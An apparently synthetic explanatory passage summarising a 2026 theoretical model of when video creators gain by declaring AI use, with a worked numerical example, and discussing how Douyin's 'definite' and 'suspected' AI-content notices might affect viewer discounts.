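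*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a creator's choice to declare or hide the use of AI. Viewers value a labelled video at a fraction *f* of its quality. If the creator hides the use of AI and the platform flags it, viewers apply a further discount *k* for the concealment. As an illustration, suppose a video is worth 100 to viewers without a label, the platform catches half of undeclared AI videos, and being caught halves the value left after the label (*k* = 0.5). If a label leaves 80% of the value, declaring yields 80 and hiding yields an average of 70. If it leaves only 60%, declaring yields 60 and hiding yields an average of 65. With these numbers, declaring is better for the creator only if the label removes less than a third of the video's value.

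The Chinese wording may affect both discounts. Douyin puts a definite notice on content whose creator declares AI use, and a suspected notice on undeclared content that its detector flags. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, definite notices had little effect on avoidance, while suspected notices had a large effect. So the difference in wording would act as a mild penalty for concealment, on top of any cut in reach. An illustrator whose hand-drawn work the detector flags by mistake would face the same penalty.
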